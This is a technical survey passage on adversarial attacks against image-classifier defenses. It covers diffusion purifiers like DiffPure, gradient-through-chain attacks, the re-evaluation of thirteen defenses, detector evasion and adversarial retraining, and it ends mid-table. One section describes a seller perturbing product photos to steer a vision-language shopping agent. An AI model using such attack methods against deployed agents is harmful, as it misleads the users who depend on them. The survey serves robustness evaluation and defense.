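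If so, the benefit comes from the averaging, and it may matter little whether the attacker knows the draws. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) supports this view by proving that a majority vote over enough draws, fixed in advance, gives a deterministic classifier nearly as robust as the random one. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests purifiers that lose most of their robustness only when the attacker knows every random choice. This seems to conflict with the first result, but such an attacker targets a single fixed version of the purifier, which is much easier to attack than a vote over many.

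## How diffusion purifiers are attacked

A diffusion model is a generative network trained to remove noise. Developers add noise to real images in many small steps, and the network learns to undo each step. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a realistic image. A diffusion purifier puts such a network in front of a classifier. It adds enough noise to an incoming image to mask an adversarial perturbation, removes the noise, and passes the result to the classifier.

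Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure, the diffusion purifier that later work most often attacks, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They reported 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a budget of 8/255, higher than any of the classifiers trained on perturbed images that they compared it with. Within two years, two other groups had brought that figure below 47% without changing the defense, mostly by computing better gradients.

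### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion models measure noise on a time scale from 0, a clean image, to 1, pure noise. DiffPure takes an input $x$, jumps to a chosen time $t^*$, and computes

$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as $t^*$ rises. The network then removes the noise in small steps until it is back at time 0, with a little new randomness at each step. For CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, Nie and colleagues set $t^*$ to 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, $a$ is then about 0.90 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels out of 255, while the attacker can move a pixel by only eight.

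More noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture, so the best $t^*$ is an intermediate value. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and perturbed images grow closer as noise is added. They also bound the distance between the purified and clean images by the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with $t^*$. That bound is smallest when there is no purification, so it can't show that DiffPure removes perturbations, and the evidence that it does is experimental.

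In one experiment by Nie and colleagues, a version of DiffPure that denoises without randomness kept 39.9% accuracy under the same attack that left the random version with 70.6%. They credit the randomness with making the defense stronger, but it may also have made their attack weaker.

### Getting a gradient through the chain

DiffPure can run a network with tens of layers hundreds of times in sequence. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) describes three obstacles for an attacker: vanishing or exploding gradients, fresh noise on every run, and memory use. To compute gradients, standard software stores the output of every layer, so memory use grows with the number of denoising steps. BPDA with the identity avoids backpropagating through these steps, but it also ignores how the purifier responds to the perturbation. DiffPure still had 81.4% accuracy against this attack in Nie and colleagues'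 tests.

Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process and finds the gradient by solving a second equation backward along the path. The solver recomputes the path instead of storing it, which keeps memory use constant, but the recomputed path is only approximate. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *Unlocking The Potential of Adaptive Attacks on Diffusion-Based Purification*, also found a bug in the standard software. Denoising stops just short of time 0, typically at 0.00001, and the code carried this offset into every later step on the way back. The network therefore ran at slightly wrong times, and the errors built up. Kassis and colleagues report that the adjoint attack became far more effective after they corrected the times.

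Activation checkpointing avoids the approximation. Write $z_0$ for the noised image, $z_N$ for the purified one, and $D_k$ for the denoising step that turns $z_k$ into $z_{k+1}$. The attacker runs the purifier forward once and saves only these images, not the layers in between. The classifier supplies the gradient $g_N$ at the purified image, and the attacker works backwards:

$$g_k = J_{D_k}(z_k)^{\top}\, g_{k+1}$$

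At each $k$, the attacker reruns one denoising step from its saved image, computes $g_k$, and then frees the memory. Every denoising step therefore runs twice. Multiplying $g_0$ by $\sqrt{a}$ gives the gradient for the original input. Kang and colleagues attacked chains of 1,000 steps this way, while an earlier method that kept every layer in memory couldn't reach 30 steps.

Checkpointing gives an exact gradient only if the second run of each step matches the first, and in practice it often didn't. *DiffBreak*, a later and much revised version of Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), lists faults in all the earlier implementations it examined. Some rounded the time steps differently in the two runs. A more serious fault affects guided purifiers, which repeatedly compare the partly denoised image with the original input and steer the image towards it. This comparison gives the perturbation a second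 route to the classifier, which ordinary checkpointing leaves out of the gradient. Some recent purifiers start from pure noise and use the input only for guidance, so an attack that ignores this route has no gradient to follow. When the guidance is itself a gradient, as it often is, including the route requires second derivatives, which standard software doesn't compute by default.

If backpropagating through the whole chain takes too much memory or compute, an attacker can use a shorter chain, because diffusion models can remove the same total amount of noise in a few large steps or many small ones. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) backpropagate through a version with few steps and use its gradient in place of the full purifier's. BPDA also relies on a substitute, but the short chain is a much better one than the identity because it does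 the same job as the full chain with the same network. It also has fewer random draws, so its gradient is less noisy.

Attackers handle the remaining randomness with EOT, which averages gradients over several random draws. Lee and Kim averaged 20 draws at each of 200 PGD steps, or 4,000 gradient computations per image. Kassis and colleagues processed the draws in parallel and stopped work on an image once the attack had succeeded, which let them use up to 128 draws per step on CIFAR-10. Kang and colleagues kept optimizing after the first error, because a random defense can misclassify an image once by chance and they wanted to make errors more likely on the next run.

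### Attacking the intermediate steps

Kang and colleagues also tried to get around vanishing gradients by giving the attack something to aim for partway along the chain. Let $x_t$ be the input with noise added up to time $t$, and $x'_t$ the partly denoised image when the purifier passes the same time on its way back. If denoising works, the two should be similar. The attack maximizes

$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_t\left[w(t)\, d(x_t, x'_t)\right]$$

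where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $d$ is a distance, and $w(t)$ and $\lambda$ are weights. The second term pushes the denoised images away from where they should be. For times near the start of denoising, its gradient passes through only a few network calls, so it is less likely to vanish. Kang and colleagues found that spreading the term over the whole chain worked better than using only the beginning or the end.

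Kassis and colleagues dispute that this helps. In their tests, the extra loss got in the way of the optimization, and standard attacks with correct gradients did better. They explain this by pointing out that the classifier is fixed, so a perturbation can only cause an error by changing which purified images the diffusion model is likely to produce:

$$\nabla_x \Pr(\text{error} \mid x) = \int \Pr(\text{error} \mid z_N)\; \nabla_x\, p(z_N \mid x)\; dz_N$$

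An ordinary gradient attack therefore already targets the diffusion model, without a special loss. The paper presents this as a proof that the theory behind diffusion purification fails. The equation is correct, but it applies to any random preprocessing step, even a good one, in front of a fixed classifier, so it can't be used to predict how often an attack within a given budget will succeed. It does weaken the usual argument that these purifiers always return a natural image, because they do so only if the network works properly on inputs chosen to make it fail.

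### DiffPure's robust accuracy over time

AutoAttack, which appears in the table, is a widely used package of four attacks.

| Evaluation | Attack and gradient | Data and budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA with EOT | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 81.4% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT, adjoint | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 74.4% |
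| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack, short chain | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT, short chain | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.8% |
| Kang and colleagues | DiffAttack, checkpointing | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.9% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint | ImageNet, 4/255 | 40.9% |
| Kang and colleagues | DiffAttack, checkpointing | ImageNet, 4/255 | 28.1% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are comparable with one another because the purifier and budget are the same and each figure is based on a single purification of the final image. The two ImageNet figures are comparable with each other for the same reasons.

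Lee and Kim's two PGD results give the clearest comparison, because changing only the gradient lowers accuracy by more than 27 points. The choice of attack matters too. Even with the better gradient, AutoAttack, the standard test for classifiers trained on perturbed images, would still have overestimated DiffPure's robustness by 17 points.

Kang and colleagues reached almost the same figure as Lee and Kim, but this shows little about how much attacking intermediate steps helps. They compared DiffAttack with the adjoint attack, which differs in both gradient and loss, and Lee and Kim reached their figure without an intermediate loss. The close match is also partly luck. Every accuracy that Kang and colleagues report for DiffAttack is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests that they tested it on about 128 images. With so few, the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower.

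*ADBM* (2024), which proposes another purifier, judges the earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient and uses PGD with checkpointing and many draws. With one common way of denoising, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 41% and 42.2% whether the purifier took 1 step or 100. This suggests that the remaining accuracy does not come from the length of the chain, because accuracy should otherwise have been lower with 1 step.

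Kassis and colleagues report much lower figures. The main result in the first version of their paper is robustness below 21% under AutoAttack with corrected gradients, again with a single purification. In the later version, robustness is below 17.19%, but this figure isn't comparable with the others because it was measured under a stricter rule, where the attacker gets several random purifications of each image and succeeds if any of them leads to an error.

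The rule makes a large difference. Suppose each purification of an attacked image has a 20% chance of producing a wrong label. A test with one purification gives 80% accuracy. If the attacker can submit the image ten times, the classifier is right all ten times with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If the defender takes a majority vote over many purifications, the answer will almost always be right. The relevant number depends on how the classifier is used. A login system can block a user after a few failures, but a spammer can usually send the same picture as often as they like.

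Kassis and colleagues recommend the majority vote, and found that it kept part of DiffPure's robustness against norm-bounded attacks. They then attacked it with low-frequency perturbations, which are smooth changes spread across neighboring pixels. Noise dilutes these less than sharp changes to individual pixels. They report robustness of about 0% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even with voting. *TARO* repeats the attack on CIFAR-10 and also reports 0.0% for a newer variant of DiffPure. However, the attack limits the change by a measure of visual similarity rather than a cap on each pixel, so it may exceed the 8/255 limit that applies to other attacks. A defender can therefore fairly argue that the 0% is not comparable to the 46.8%.

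### Compression and realistic reconstructions

Compressing and decompressing an image also discards fine detail, which may remove the perturbation. JPEG offers little protection against an attacker who knows it is being used. Newer compression models are neural networks, and some learn to produce realistic images. If compression discards the texture of leaves, these models fill in a plausible texture, while models trained only to stay close to the original tend to leave a blur.

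Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested whether this realism matters for robustness. They used PGD through the whole defended model, BPDA with the identity, BPDA with a network trained to imitate the compressor, and an attack that ignores the classifier and makes the reconstruction as bad as possible. Two of the compression models, MRIC and CRDR, have a setting for realism, so they also tried computing the gradient at one setting and attacking at another. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet under the most effective attack on each model, though they ran only PGD on MRIC.

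| Compression model | 4/255, low realism | 4/255, high realism | 8/255, low realism | 8/255, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRIC | 26.7% | 39.0% | 12.2% | 21.1% |
| CRDR | 16.3% | 34.5% | 8.6% | 21.2% |
| Hyperprior (low), HiFiC (high) | 1.0% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 6.7% |

MRIC and CRDR are the best evidence, because each is a single network with only the realism setting changed. One explanation from Räber and colleagues is that realistic reconstructions contain fewer artifacts unfamiliar to the classifier. Another is that the invented detail may cover up what is left of the perturbation. The attacker's perturbation therefore has to still have an effect after the network replaces it with something plausible.

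They conclude that the effect isn't gradient masking. That may be right, but their attacks used only 10 PGD steps by default, compared with 200 in Lee and Kim's tests of DiffPure, and a longer attack could narrow the gap. They are fairly careful here, describing realism as an obstacle that future attacks need to overcome. These compressors are also deterministic and take far less compute to run than diffusion models, so much longer attacks are technically feasible. Even under the short attacks, accuracy with high realism was at most 8% at 16/255.

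### One attack for many purifiers

Diffusion purifiers have not been tested thoroughly because attacking them takes so much computation, but an attacker may not need that much. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, computed perturbations on one purifier that takes little computation and tried them on eight others. This surrogate uses DDIM, which denoises in relatively few steps, and the attack is plain PGD with EOT. The targets were a mean filter, added noise with smoothing, JPEG, and five diffusion purifiers including DiffPure. With a budget of 4/255, the perturbations fooled the defended models 80.4% of the time on average, even though the attack had no access to the target purifiers.

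To avoid inflating this figure, Wang and colleagues limited perturbations to 4/255 and counted only images that every system had classified correctly before the attack. Many studies of transfer use 16/255, which can damage the image enough to confuse almost any classifier.

However, all the defended models shared the same classifier, and the attacker had it. This is the gray-box attacker who knows $T$ but not $P$, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the classifier were also secret. Wang and colleagues kept the classifier fixed to isolate the purifiers. They argue that sharing it can't fully explain the result, because perturbations computed through weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong diffusion ones. The experiment is close to the real situation of a defender who has put a private purifier in front of a public classifier. It also counts against defenses that switch between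 purifiers at random, since one perturbation may work on all of them.

### Purifiers for screenshots

AI agents that shop or browse often read the screen as an image. A seller who controls one product photo could perturb it so that the agent picks that product. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested diffusion purifiers on an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes images and text. Some of the test images were web-shop pages with five products, where the attacker controls the photo of one product that the agent should not pick. Others were photographs containing text that the agent has to read.

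Diffusion models usually work at a fixed image size, which causes a problem for screenshots but not for small test images. Shrinking the text photographs to 256 by 256 pixels lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 percentage points, even without an attack. Cutting the images into overlapping tiles at full resolution reduced the loss to 4.0 points, but this required a vote over 20 purifications.

On the shop pages, a purifier called Divide-and-Conquer kept 85.0% accuracy, while JPEG, added noise and coarser brightness levels kept at most 40.0% when tuned to lose no more clean accuracy than the purifier. The perturbation limit was 64/255, so the perturbations were visible, and the attacker had optimized them to survive compression and resizing. Lin and colleagues call the attack grey-box because the attacker had the agent's model, but the attacker didn't know about the purifier. The test used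 only 60 pages, and the 95% interval for the purifier's accuracy runs from 76.7% to 92.5%.

In an earlier experiment they cite, JPEG compression reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, but optimizing the attacks through the compression raised it to 53.3%.

For this reason Lin and colleagues also built a secondary attack. It starts from an oblivious perturbation and takes 60 more steps through the purifier, using BPDA wherever a step has no derivative. To check the attack, they continue it to 180 steps, since accuracy still falling after 60 would mean they had stopped too early. They also raise the budget and check that accuracy doesn't rise with it. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so a rise would mean the attack is missing perturbations that exist. They treat the accuracy left by this attack as an upper bound on the true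 robust accuracy.

### What defenders still claim

New purifiers with higher reported accuracy continue to appear. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, report 58.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure in the same comparison, and their purifier takes only about 0.2 seconds per image. The DiffPure figure is consistent with the re-evaluations, so the attack probably wasn't weak against DiffPure, but it may still be weak against DBLP, which works differently. Huang and colleagues also train their purifier on perturbations computed without it, as Gu and Rigazio did with their autoencoder.

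Lee and Kim had the same difficulty when they attacked DiffPure and then proposed an improved purifier. Räber and colleagues point out that Lee and Kim tested the new purifier only with the attack that had worked on DiffPure, and that an attack tailored to it would probably lower its accuracy.

*TARO* claims that its purifier stays substantially robust under the low-frequency attack that reduced the DiffPure variant's robustness to zero. It also finds that the purifier resists perturbations computed on that variant. Passing this gray-box test is much weaker evidence than surviving an attack computed through the purifier itself.

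Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, argue that random purifiers can lose most of their accuracy once an attacker knows the random choices, so they fix the noise in advance and assume that the attacker knows it. Their purifier searches near the input for an image that a denoising network can reconstruct well even after small changes. They report large gains over earlier purifiers under this kind of attack. Because the noise is fixed, evaluators don't need EOT, so testing takes less computation and the results are easier to repeat. But the search is a long chain of steps that use the network's gradients, so an exact attack has to compute second derivatives through all of them. Whether the reported gains hold depends on how well the attack does this.

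Some diffusion purifiers have proven robustness guarantees from randomized smoothing. Kassis and colleagues don't attack these because they consider the guarantees too limited for practical use. The guarantees cover only small $\ell_2$ perturbations, and computing one can take thousands of purifications per image.

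## How to tell a robust defense from a weak second attack

When a second attack mostly fails, either the defended model makes few errors within the budget or the attack has missed many of them. The measured robust accuracy is the same in both cases. The first published figure for DiffPure, for instance, was high largely because the attack was weak. A tester can often tell the two cases apart by checking for properties that any strong attack must have.

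### Thirteen defenses, attacked again

Tramèr and colleagues provide the best evidence of how such attacks go wrong. They picked thirteen defenses from the leading machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS to cover a range of ideas. Nearly all the designers had already run adaptive attacks, though three of the papers had no explicit adaptive test. For each defense, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and the code, wrote down why the original attack might have failed, and tested their guess with the simplest attack they could. They got around all thirteen without inventing a new technique, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results.

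The table covers six of the defenses, all tested on CIFAR-10. The budget was about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01 (about 2.5/255). "Adversarial training" means training a model on perturbed images.

| Defense | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy after the new attack | Main fault in the earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Relied on gradients that the defense had made useless |
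| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Numerically unstable loss |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Steps too few and too small |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaged finished perturbations instead of gradients |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Used one random draw per step |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, two versions | 30% and 55% | 11% and 37% | Loss could rise without causing an error |

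### Checks on a failed attack

As in the test of the screenshot purifiers, the tester should run the attack for more steps and restart it from several random points. If accuracy keeps falling, the earlier figure was too high.

The ensemble diversity defense trains several networks to differ in how they score the wrong classes. Its designers attacked it with 10 steps, each a tenth of the budget. Those steps can move a pixel by at most the budget, so an attack that starts at a random point may not reach the opposite edge of the allowed range. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, and more steps made no further difference. Attacking each image three times lowered it to 7%.

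The attack had converged at 7% accuracy, which a tester might reasonably have reported. The researchers then switched to an attack that starts from a heavily distorted, misclassified image and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original. Accuracy fell to 5%, and to 0% after a few repeats. Convergence shows only that one attack can't lower accuracy any further, and it is more useful to try a different kind of attack than another variant of PGD.

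The tester should also raise the perturbation budget until there is effectively no limit. A working attack must then reduce accuracy to 0%, because it can replace each picture with one from another class. Reducing accuracy to chance isn't enough, since replacing every picture with the same plain grey image would do that.

The paper on the error-correcting codes defense reported nearly 40% accuracy against an attack with a budget of 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so with ten equally common classes no classifier can be right more than about 10% of the time. The paper nevertheless cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. The attack was weak because a chain of logarithms and exponentials in the code made the gradients unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations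 and changed the loss, which lowered accuracy at the normal budget to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with five restarts, lowered it to below 5%.

Another check is to compare the white-box attack with black-box attacks. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack succeeds more often, the white-box attack is weak. This check matters most when a defense damages gradients, as k-Winners-Take-All does on purpose. That defense keeps the $k$ largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to the input make the network's output jump.

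The defense's designers tried perturbations transferred from a separately trained copy and called this the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because transferred perturbations usually succeed less than half the time and so can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. Tramèr's group instead estimated the slope over a wider area, using 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step. This attack succeeded on almost every image, which showed that the defense had removed the robustness that the network's adversarial training would normally provide.

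The same logic applies to oblivious attacks, since an attacker who knows about a defense can always ignore it. Mixup inference blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the classifier's scores over the blends. The designers' oblivious attack left 63.4% accuracy, and their adaptive attack left about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues considered this gap suspiciously small. In the code, the adaptive attack averaged the perturbations from several PGD runs, each of which was ineffective. When Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at every step, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the underlying classifier's 42.5% without mixing.

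Implementation errors can be harder to spot. In another of the thirteen papers, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one common loss and over 32% with another, although the two usually give similar results. The designers' code left out the sign operation in the PGD update. The first loss has a tiny gradient when the classifier is confident, so without the sign operation the attack barely changed the input.

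### A loss that rises without an error

An attack can converge and still fail because it maximizes the wrong quantity. A higher loss has to mean that the attack is closer to success, a property Tramèr and colleagues call consistency. Without consistency, even a perfect optimizer may not find an error.

They initially expected asymmetrical adversarial training to withstand their attacks. It uses ten detectors, one per class. Each learns to accept clean images of its own class and reject perturbed images of the others. In one version, the predicted label is the class whose detector gives the highest score $h_i$, and the defense rejects the image if that score is too low. The designers' attack maximized

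$$L(x', y) = \max_{i \neq y} h_i(x')$$

where $x'$ is the perturbed image and $y$ is the correct class. Suppose the correct detector scores 5 and the best wrong one scores 3. If the attacker raises both by 4, the loss increases from 3 to 7, but the correct detector still wins by 9 to 7.

Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a wrong class $t$ and maximized the margin

$$h_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x')$$

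This quantity is positive exactly when the model outputs $t$. Once it was positive, the attack raised $h_t$ further so that the defense would not reject the image. The attack was run for each of the nine wrong classes, and the best result was kept. Robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, with the threshold set so that the defense rejected 5% of clean images.

In the other version, an ordinary classifier picks the label, and only that class's detector determines whether the image is accepted. After fooling the classifier, the designers' attack raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes, so it could use its budget on a detector that didn't affect the outcome. Targeting the detector for the class the classifier picked lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

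### Finding where the remaining accuracy comes from

ME-Net is a preprocessing defense that randomly deletes a large share of an image's pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. The classifier learns from images processed the same way. The designers tested it with BPDA, black-box attacks and two adaptive attacks of their own. Both adaptive attacks did much worse than BPDA, which should have been a warning. The designers also restarted the attack several times, but restarts don't fix a gradient that reflects only one random choice of deleted pixels.

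Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced the BPDA attack on ME-Net, which left the standard model with 35% accuracy and the adversarially trained model with 50%. Averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions per step lowered these figures to 15% and 32%. With adversarial training alone, the same type of classifier reaches over 40%, so adding ME-Net had reduced robustness. They think this is probably because ME-Net's designers trained on perturbations from the weaker attack, the same problem as with thermometer encoding. The designers also tested with that attack, so their results did not show the loss.

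The 15% accuracy left on the standard model might have been another sign of a weak attack, so they looked for its source. ME-Net changes images too much for the identity function to approximate it well in BPDA, but approximating only the reconstruction step made the attack slightly worse. They then attacked the classifier without the preprocessing and could not get its accuracy below 10%. Some of the robustness was therefore probably real, and it came from training on damaged images rather than from cleaning the input. Tracing the remaining accuracy to a source in this way is better evidence that an attack is close to its limit than running another thousand PGD steps.

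### Ten detectors

A defender can also try to detect perturbed images and reject them. Carlini and Wagner tested ten such methods from seven papers and evaded all of them with white-box attacks. They concluded that five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One of the ten was Grosse and colleagues' retrained classifier, which Carlini and Wagner evaded with only slightly larger perturbations.

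The hardest of the ten detectors to evade also shows how the result of a first adaptive attack can be misleading. This detector runs the classifier 30 times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and flags the image if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and this measure of variation into one function and attacked it, but the detector still caught 60% of the perturbations. They could have reported this as evidence that the detector was robust to an informed attacker.

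Instead, they traced the failure to the loss. The measure of variation used the network's output probabilities, which differ by orders of magnitude from one input to another, so no single setting could balance the size of the perturbation against evading the detector. They then fixed several random versions of the network and looked for a perturbation that fooled them all. This succeeded 98% of the time. The average $\ell_2$ distortion on MNIST was 3.68, compared with 2.05 for an undefended network. On CIFAR-10 it was about five times that of an undefended network, although the changes were still invisible. They considered this defense the only one of the ten they hadn't completely broken, so it had some value, but far less than the first attack suggested.

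A detector by Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues takes the classifier's inner layers as input instead of the image. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it and confirmed that it caught 99% of perturbations from two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, also computed without the detector, it caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images. An attack computed on the classifier and detector together defeated it completely and raised the average distortion only from 0.169 to 0.227.

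This detector was hard to train, so a better-trained one might have done somewhat better. It was also trained on perturbations computed in advance, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the defender trained the detector against an attacker who was trying to evade it at the same time.

### An attack that made Hedge Defense look stronger

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, propose a preprocessing step that adds a perturbation of its own. Their method, Hedge Defense, works with a classifier $T$ that has had adversarial training. For each incoming image $x'$, it looks for a nearby image that raises the losses for all classes at once:

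$$x_{\text{hed}} = \arg\max_{\|x'' - x'\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \; \sum_{c} L(T(x''), c)$$

The method starts from random noise and takes 20 PGD-like steps. The reasoning is that adversarial training makes the loss for the correct class less sensitive to small changes than the losses for the other classes, so pushing against every class should raise the losses for the wrong classes most.

Wu and colleagues report that Hedge Defense raised their best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.16% to 72.66%. The attack was oblivious, meaning that it was computed on the model without the defense. They justify leaving out the defense by arguing that a defense should not interfere with the attack and that including it makes attacks much less effective, but the deployed model includes the defense.

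They did try two attacks that took the defense into account. In the first, they applied one defensive step to the image after each attack step, and robust accuracy rose above 80%. They don't say which model this was, but oblivious PGD, which ignores the defense, had left robust accuracy at 71.4% or lower on all their CIFAR-10 models with Hedge Defense in place. The 80% therefore overstates the model's robust accuracy, since an attacker would have done better by ignoring the defense. The attack was weak, probably because the defensive step kept pushing the image back towards the correct class, undoing part of the previous attack step.

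Wu and colleagues' second attempt was BPDA with the identity, which kept the attacker's image separate from the defended one. On one model, accuracy with Hedge Defense was 66.38% under oblivious PGD and 65.78% under this attack. The attack passes the comparison with an oblivious attack, but by only 0.6 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the defense's benefit survives.

Their own results give a lower figure for the same model. When they counted an image as lost if any of nine oblivious attacks succeeded, accuracy with the defense was 63.10%. Nine attacks combined have an advantage over a single one, but robust accuracy can't be higher than the lowest valid result. Without the defense, accuracy under the same nine attacks was 60.08%, so the measured benefit is about 3 percentage points, and that estimate doesn't include any strong adaptive attack.

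The second attack also leaves out how the perturbation changes the defense's steps. Those steps use the sign of a gradient, which jumps between $-1$ and $1$. Away from the jumps, the identity is the correct derivative, but at the jumps the attacker can change what the defense does, much as in the pixel-rounding example. An attack that replaces the sign with a smooth function and averages over several random starts of the defense would be a more convincing test.

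*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) studied a range of similar defenses, which run an optimization for each prediction. None significantly improved on ordinary fixed defenses, and some made the underlying model less robust while taking more computation. Croce and colleagues still think the approach is promising if designers test it more thoroughly.

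### What an evaluation can establish

The checks in this section are for attacks that fail. One perturbation within the budget that makes the model misclassify an image is enough to refute a claim of robustness on that image. Anyone can verify it by running the model, and it doesn't matter how the attacker found it. Tramèr and colleagues knowingly used an inconsistent loss against a defense that takes a majority vote of three networks, and still reduced its accuracy to 1.5%.

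A failed attack that passes every check can support a claim of robustness but can't prove it. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the two versions of asymmetrical adversarial training to 11% and 37%, and thought a better attack was unlikely to lower these figures much. The defense and their attack were both simple, and doubling the steps to 200 and using 10 restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. These are good reasons, but Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation remains empirical because the defense has no mathematical guarantee.

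A fixed set of attacks can't settle whether a defense is robust or the attacks were too weak. Tramèr and colleagues propose an informal rule that for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack's results, available for four of the thirteen defenses, are consistent with this rule. It succeeded only partly against two of the four, while attacks designed for those two broke them completely.

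## The retraining loop and whether it settles

A fixed set of perturbations is unreliable training data for much the same reason that a fixed set of attacks is an unreliable test. The obvious remedy is to repeatedly attack the trained defense and retrain it on the resulting perturbations. Whether this process ever ends depends largely on what the defender does with the old perturbations.

### Two training objectives

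Write $\theta$ for the weights the defender can change, which may belong to the preprocessing step, the classifier or both, and $F_\theta$ for the defended model. A defender who trains on perturbations computed in advance solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(F_{\theta}(x + r_0(x)),\, y)\right]$$

where $r_0(x)$ is the stored perturbation for image $x$, usually computed on the undefended classifier. It stays the same however $\theta$ changes. Mądry and colleagues train on a different objective, known as min-max:

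$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|r\| \leq \epsilon} L(F_{\theta}(x + r),\, y)\right]$$

Here the perturbation is the worst one within the budget $\epsilon$ for the current weights, so it changes whenever they do.

The stored perturbation $r_0(x)$ is also within the budget, so for any given weights the first loss can't be higher than the second. But the second loss can be high even when the first is low. Suppose every stored perturbation is the same pattern $v$, and the preprocessing step subtracts $v$ when it detects that pattern and otherwise leaves the image alone. The first loss is then as low as the loss on clean images, but any other pattern that fooled the classifier without preprocessing still fools it.

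The gap is large even for a network trained on the min-max objective. Mądry and colleagues trained such a network on CIFAR-10, and it had 87.3% accuracy on clean images. Under seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 86.0% when they computed the perturbations on a copy trained only on clean images, and 50.0% when they computed them on the network itself.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the defender trains on whatever perturbation an attack such as PGD finds. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) points out that this replaces the true objective with a surrogate, and that training may lower the surrogate without lowering the true risk.

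### The loop and its variants

The retraining loop has five steps:

1. Attack the current defended model $F_\theta$ to get a perturbation for each training image.
2. Add these perturbations to a pool.
3. Mix the perturbed images with clean ones, so that the defense still works on unperturbed inputs.
4. Train the chosen weights on the mixture.
5. Attack the new defended model, and return to step 2 if the attack finds new errors.

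Mądry and colleagues use an extreme version with no pool. They compute new perturbations for every batch, which is the small group of images used for one weight update, and then discard them. They justify this with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization. If $r^*$ is the worst perturbation for the current weights, then under the theorem's conditions

$$\nabla_{\theta} \max_{\|r\| \leq \epsilon} L(F_{\theta}(x + r),\, y) = \nabla_{\theta}\, L(F_{\theta}(x + r^*),\, y)$$

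The right-hand side treats $r^*$ as a constant. The defender can therefore lower the min-max loss by running the attack, holding its result fixed, and taking an ordinary training step. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither assumption holds for a typical network attacked with PGD. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that the loss on freshly computed perturbations fell steadily during training.

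The equation holds only at the current weights. Once training has changed them substantially, $r^*$ may no longer be the worst perturbation, and further training on it may not lower the min-max loss. A defender who trains for many epochs (passes through the data) on stored perturbations takes this risk in every round.

Working in rounds is still useful because it saves computation. One gradient computation here means one forward and one backward pass through the defended model for one image. The attack takes $K$ steps, and the defender trains for $R$ rounds of $E$ epochs, always including one clean copy of each image. The example in the last column uses 20 attack steps and five rounds of ten epochs.

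| Variant | Gradient computations per training image | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New perturbations in every batch | $RE(K+2)$ | 1,100 |
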